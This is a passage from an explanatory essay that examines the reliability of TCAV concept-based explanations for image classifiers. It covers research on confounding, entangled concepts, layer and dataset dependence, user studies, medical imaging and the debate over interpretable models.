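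Kim's early experiment with captions suggested that it does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added evidence from networks they had deliberately made faulty. One of these networks estimated the age of children's bones from X-rays of the hand. The researchers, who included Kim, pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of the pre-puberty class, so the network could recognise the tag instead of the bones. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its prediction to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time. The TCAV scores exposed the fault when they tested the tag as a concept. TCAV also detected a pattern of stripes but struggled with a blurred background. Saliency maps were more prone to false alarms, often highlighting the tag even for networks that ignored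 it.

TCAV can therefore detect a strong, visible dependence, but it can also report one that doesn't exist. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), another paper Kim co-wrote, Goyal, Feder and colleagues trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, where each bar was red or green. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, but only 10% of the vertical ones. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers recoloured a bar. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

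The researchers blamed confounding. Colour and class went together in the data, and this correlation probably fooled TCAV. They proposed measuring the causal concept effect instead, which is the average change in the model's output when somebody changes the concept in an image and leaves everything else alone:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

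Here *f(I)* is the model's output for image *I*, and 𝔼 is the average over images. The *do* means deliberately changing the image, rather than searching for images that already contain the concept. An effect of 0 means the concept makes no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

Goyal and colleagues compared the two measures on the bars, on pictures of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, and on celebrity faces that a network sorted into men and women. They couldn't change the hair of real people, so they estimated its effect with StarGAN, a program that generates realistic versions of a face with different hair.

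| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect (0 = none) | TCAV score (0.5 = neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Colour of a bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 (estimate) | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 (estimate) | 1.00 |

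The two scales differ, so 0.76 and 0.58 are not directly comparable. But TCAV gave scores above 0.7 even to concepts with little or no effect, perhaps partly because the score does not measure how large an influence is.

This is a serious problem for Pichai's doctor example. If most of the training photographs of doctors show men, "male" and "doctor" are correlated, just as colour and orientation were. A network that had learned to ignore gender could still get a high score for "male". Goyal and colleagues discuss this case and write that the ideal test would be to replace each male doctor with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way and see whether the output changes. They suggested approximating this with generated images, but did not try it on doctors.

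A CAV can also mix several concepts. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles in artificial pictures of coloured shapes, where only triangles could be red. "Striped" and "triangle" correctly received high TCAV scores, but so did "red". The researchers thought the network was unlikely to be using red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. Recolouring the shapes would have given stronger evidence, since a network could have used red as an extra clue to triangles without making mistakes. However, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" did point in similar directions, so testing one partly tested the other.

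TCAV's statistical test may not catch such errors. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried it on pairs they expected to be unrelated, colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". Every result came out significant, a false positive rate of 100%. They found that the test underestimates how much scores from meaningless vectors vary. A stricter test, which shuffles the labels of the example images, reduced the rate to zero. The 100% figure depends on their intuition about which concepts are irrelevant, and a network might use colour to recognise aprons.

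Another difficulty is that the choice of example images defines the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for 32 concepts on one scene-recognition network, using two image collections. The CAVs identified their concepts reasonably well within each collection, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For "bag" it was 0.006. The researchers compared vectors, not TCAV scores, so they did not show how often a different collection would reverse a conclusion. They recommended using example images that resemble the model's training data.

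Someone who wants a particular result could exploit this dependence. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that subtle changes to the example images can make an important concept look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look important.

The answer also depends on which layer of the network the analyst tests. Nicolson and colleagues tested "striped" at several layers of a common image classifier, and their CAVs identified stripes with more than 96% accuracy at every one. At a late layer, stripes appeared to count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard", but at earlier layers the network appeared not to be sensitive to stripes for these classes. Across 16 concepts and six classes, 14% of the combinations had a consistency score of 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest in the direction of the influence.

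Researchers are still working on these weaknesses. *GCAV* (2025) presents a version of the method whose scores vary less from layer to layer. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that CAVs become more stable as the number of random pictures grows, but warned that TCAV scores may not. Schnoor and colleagues explain that when a concept has almost no influence, the derivatives are close to zero, so tiny fluctuations keep flipping their signs however good the CAV is. The scores are therefore least stable for borderline concepts, where an analyst most needs a reliable answer. They also question Kim's practice of dividing the example images among many runs, and recommend training a single CAV on all the images and using their smoother score.

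These improvements address unstable scores, but a perfectly stable CAV for "male" could still contain "wears a tie" as well. A high score is a good reason to test the model by changing the person in the photograph, but it cannot replace that test.

### Can TCAV find a bias that nobody suspects?

Gender is an easy example because people already suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis from X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag, so she would test ordinary medical concepts. The researchers compared scores for such concepts in faulty and sound networks and found no statistically significant difference, whether the hidden signal was the tag, the stripes or the blur. The engineer would see normal results and have no reason to look further.

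They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants looked at explanations of a network that recognises dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible spurious signals.

TCAV users gave a faulty network a median rating of 2 if they had been warned and 3 if they had not. People who saw only the network's predictions gave it 4 in both groups, and warned participants who used saliency maps gave it 3. TCAV was the only method with which people rejected a faulty network, and they did so only after a warning. The warning also made people more sceptical in general, since warned TCAV users gave even the sound network 3, while unwarned users gave it 4. Still, this is some of the best evidence that TCAV is useful in practice.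 It helped people confirm a suspicion, which is how Kim had described its use by doctors.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of some explanation methods. It proposes a common measure of whether explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound models when the spurious signal is unknown. Even a clear difference would be of limited help to an engineer who has no sound model to compare with the faulty one.

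Automatic discovery of concepts, which Kim mentioned to Quanta, could reduce the need to guess. In 2019 she and other researchers published a method that cuts pictures into pieces and groups the pieces that produce similar activations. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, ruled it out for skin images because the signs of disease overlap and can't be cut apart. A person also has to recognise that a discovered concept is a problem. For example, a group of image corners with letters on them means little to somebody who doesn't know that one hospital tags its X-rays.

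### Does measuring bias make a system fairer?

TCAV doesn't change the model. If a high score for "male" leads developers to collect more photographs of female doctors and retrain the network, the retraining may make it fairer. They would then have to check the new network's mistakes, because a lower score for "male" wouldn't show whether the network recognises women as reliably as men.

Skin cancer, Pichai's other example, shows why these checks are separate. Lucieri and colleagues used TCAV on a real network that sorts skin lesions into moles, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. They trained CAVs for signs dermatologists look for and repeated the training 20 times for each sign. The scores largely agreed with the medical literature. Irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil counted toward melanoma, while a regular network of pigment counted toward a mole. The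 researchers hoped results like these would give doctors more confidence in such systems.

That confidence may be premature. Nicolson and colleagues trained their own melanoma network and used medical labels from one of the same image collections. With random pictures for comparison, their CAVs recognised the medical signs with only 50–65% accuracy. Using pictures that lacked the sign instead raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other. The TCAV scores still linked irregular signs to melanoma, as expected. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. TCAV scores that match medical textbooks are therefore weak evidence that a network reasons like a doctor.

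Lucieri and colleagues did not include skin tone among their concepts, and adding it would not have shown whether the network's error rates differed by skin tone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network detects 90 of 100 melanomas on lighter skin and 70 of 100 on darker skin. The TCAV score for "irregular streaks" could be 0.9 in both groups, because a small step toward the concept can raise the melanoma output without changing the diagnosis. A score for "dark skin" would show whether a step toward that concept tends to raise or lower the melanoma output, but not that the network misses three times as many melanomas on darker skin. Only measuring error rates for each skin tone would show that. TCAV might then help developers look for the cause.

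Concept vectors can also change a model's behaviour, which is closer to what Google promised in its publicity. Wenkmann and Garreau note that researchers add such vectors to a model's activations, or subtract them, to push its output in a chosen direction. This is called steering, and much current work on it involves language models. In one common method, contrastive activation addition, researchers derive a vector from examples with and without a behaviour and add it while the model generates text.

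Steering has reliability problems that resemble TCAV's. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), early optimism has faded because the effect varies with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links the failures to the assumption that a model represents a concept as one straight direction. That assumption can fail if concepts are entangled or the direction changes with context. TCAV makes the same assumption. These studies don't test TCAV scores, but they show that the underlying problem persists in language models.

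### Can everyone use it?

Anyone can download TCAV's code, but running it requires access to a model's internal activations and gradients. A patient or a rejected job applicant normally doesn't have that access to the system that assessed them. Measuring the causal concept effect requires only the model's outputs, but someone still has to produce convincing altered images.

Good example images can also be hard to find. The 20 pictures that Kim mentioned to Quanta are easy to collect for stripes, but images of medical signs have to be labeled by experts. One of the collections that Lucieri and colleagues used had only 200 images, of which 25 showed "regression structures", a sign of melanoma. Many CAVs from this collection did little better than chance, which the researchers blamed on the small number of examples. Doctors also often disagree about which signs a lesion shows.

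Users then need to choose layers and comparison pictures, and to interpret the statistical test. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking whether the CAVs for related concepts are related as expected. A careful beginner could learn to do this, but would need to know more than what the word "striped" means.

User studies have mostly examined how people read finished explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 workers on Mechanical Turk, most with little knowledge of machine learning, to find concepts in pictures and predict a model's answer. The workers recognised 72% of the concepts when given a list of eight, but only 57% when given a list of 32. With eight concepts, they predicted the model's answer 65% of the time, barely better than the 60% they got with example pictures alone. The explanations were weighted lists of concepts, not TCAV scores, so the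 result applies to TCAV only indirectly. Neither these workers nor the participants in Adebayo's study had to collect examples and run TCAV themselves.

Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who had earlier developed an interpretable model with Kim, objected to relying on explanations of black-box models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that no explanation can be completely faithful to the model, because one that was would amount to the model itself. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, she wanted models that people can understand directly, and she disputed the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

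Kim had already answered a similar question in Quanta Magazine, when Pavlus asked why developers don't make systems interpretable from the beginning. She replied that models built without interpretability in mind were already doing important work everywhere, including at Google. She said "good luck with that" to anyone offering to replace them all. Her work was for people who had a model they could not change but still needed to use safely.

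Kim's reply is a good reason to develop methods like TCAV, but it doesn't make their results reliable. It is also a weak argument when a hospital or court is still choosing a model. Rudin's is stronger there, and the later studies of confounding and entangled concepts support her concern about unfaithful explanations.

But interpretable models have their own difficulties. Kim co-wrote a 2020 paper on concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-defined concepts and then base their decisions on them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in a collection of bird photographs often used for such models, the concepts were much harder to learn than the species they were supposed to explain. A model that identifies a bird by its wing pattern is easy to follow, but its explanation is of little use if it cannot recognise the pattern.

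Kim was more cautious about explaining finished models in her later papers than in her interview with Quanta in January 2019. In the interview, she said that doctors who got a high TCAV score for "blue" had "just identified a problem" in their cancer model. Three years later, she and Adebayo's team concluded that detecting spurious signals might require "a completely different paradigm of methods".
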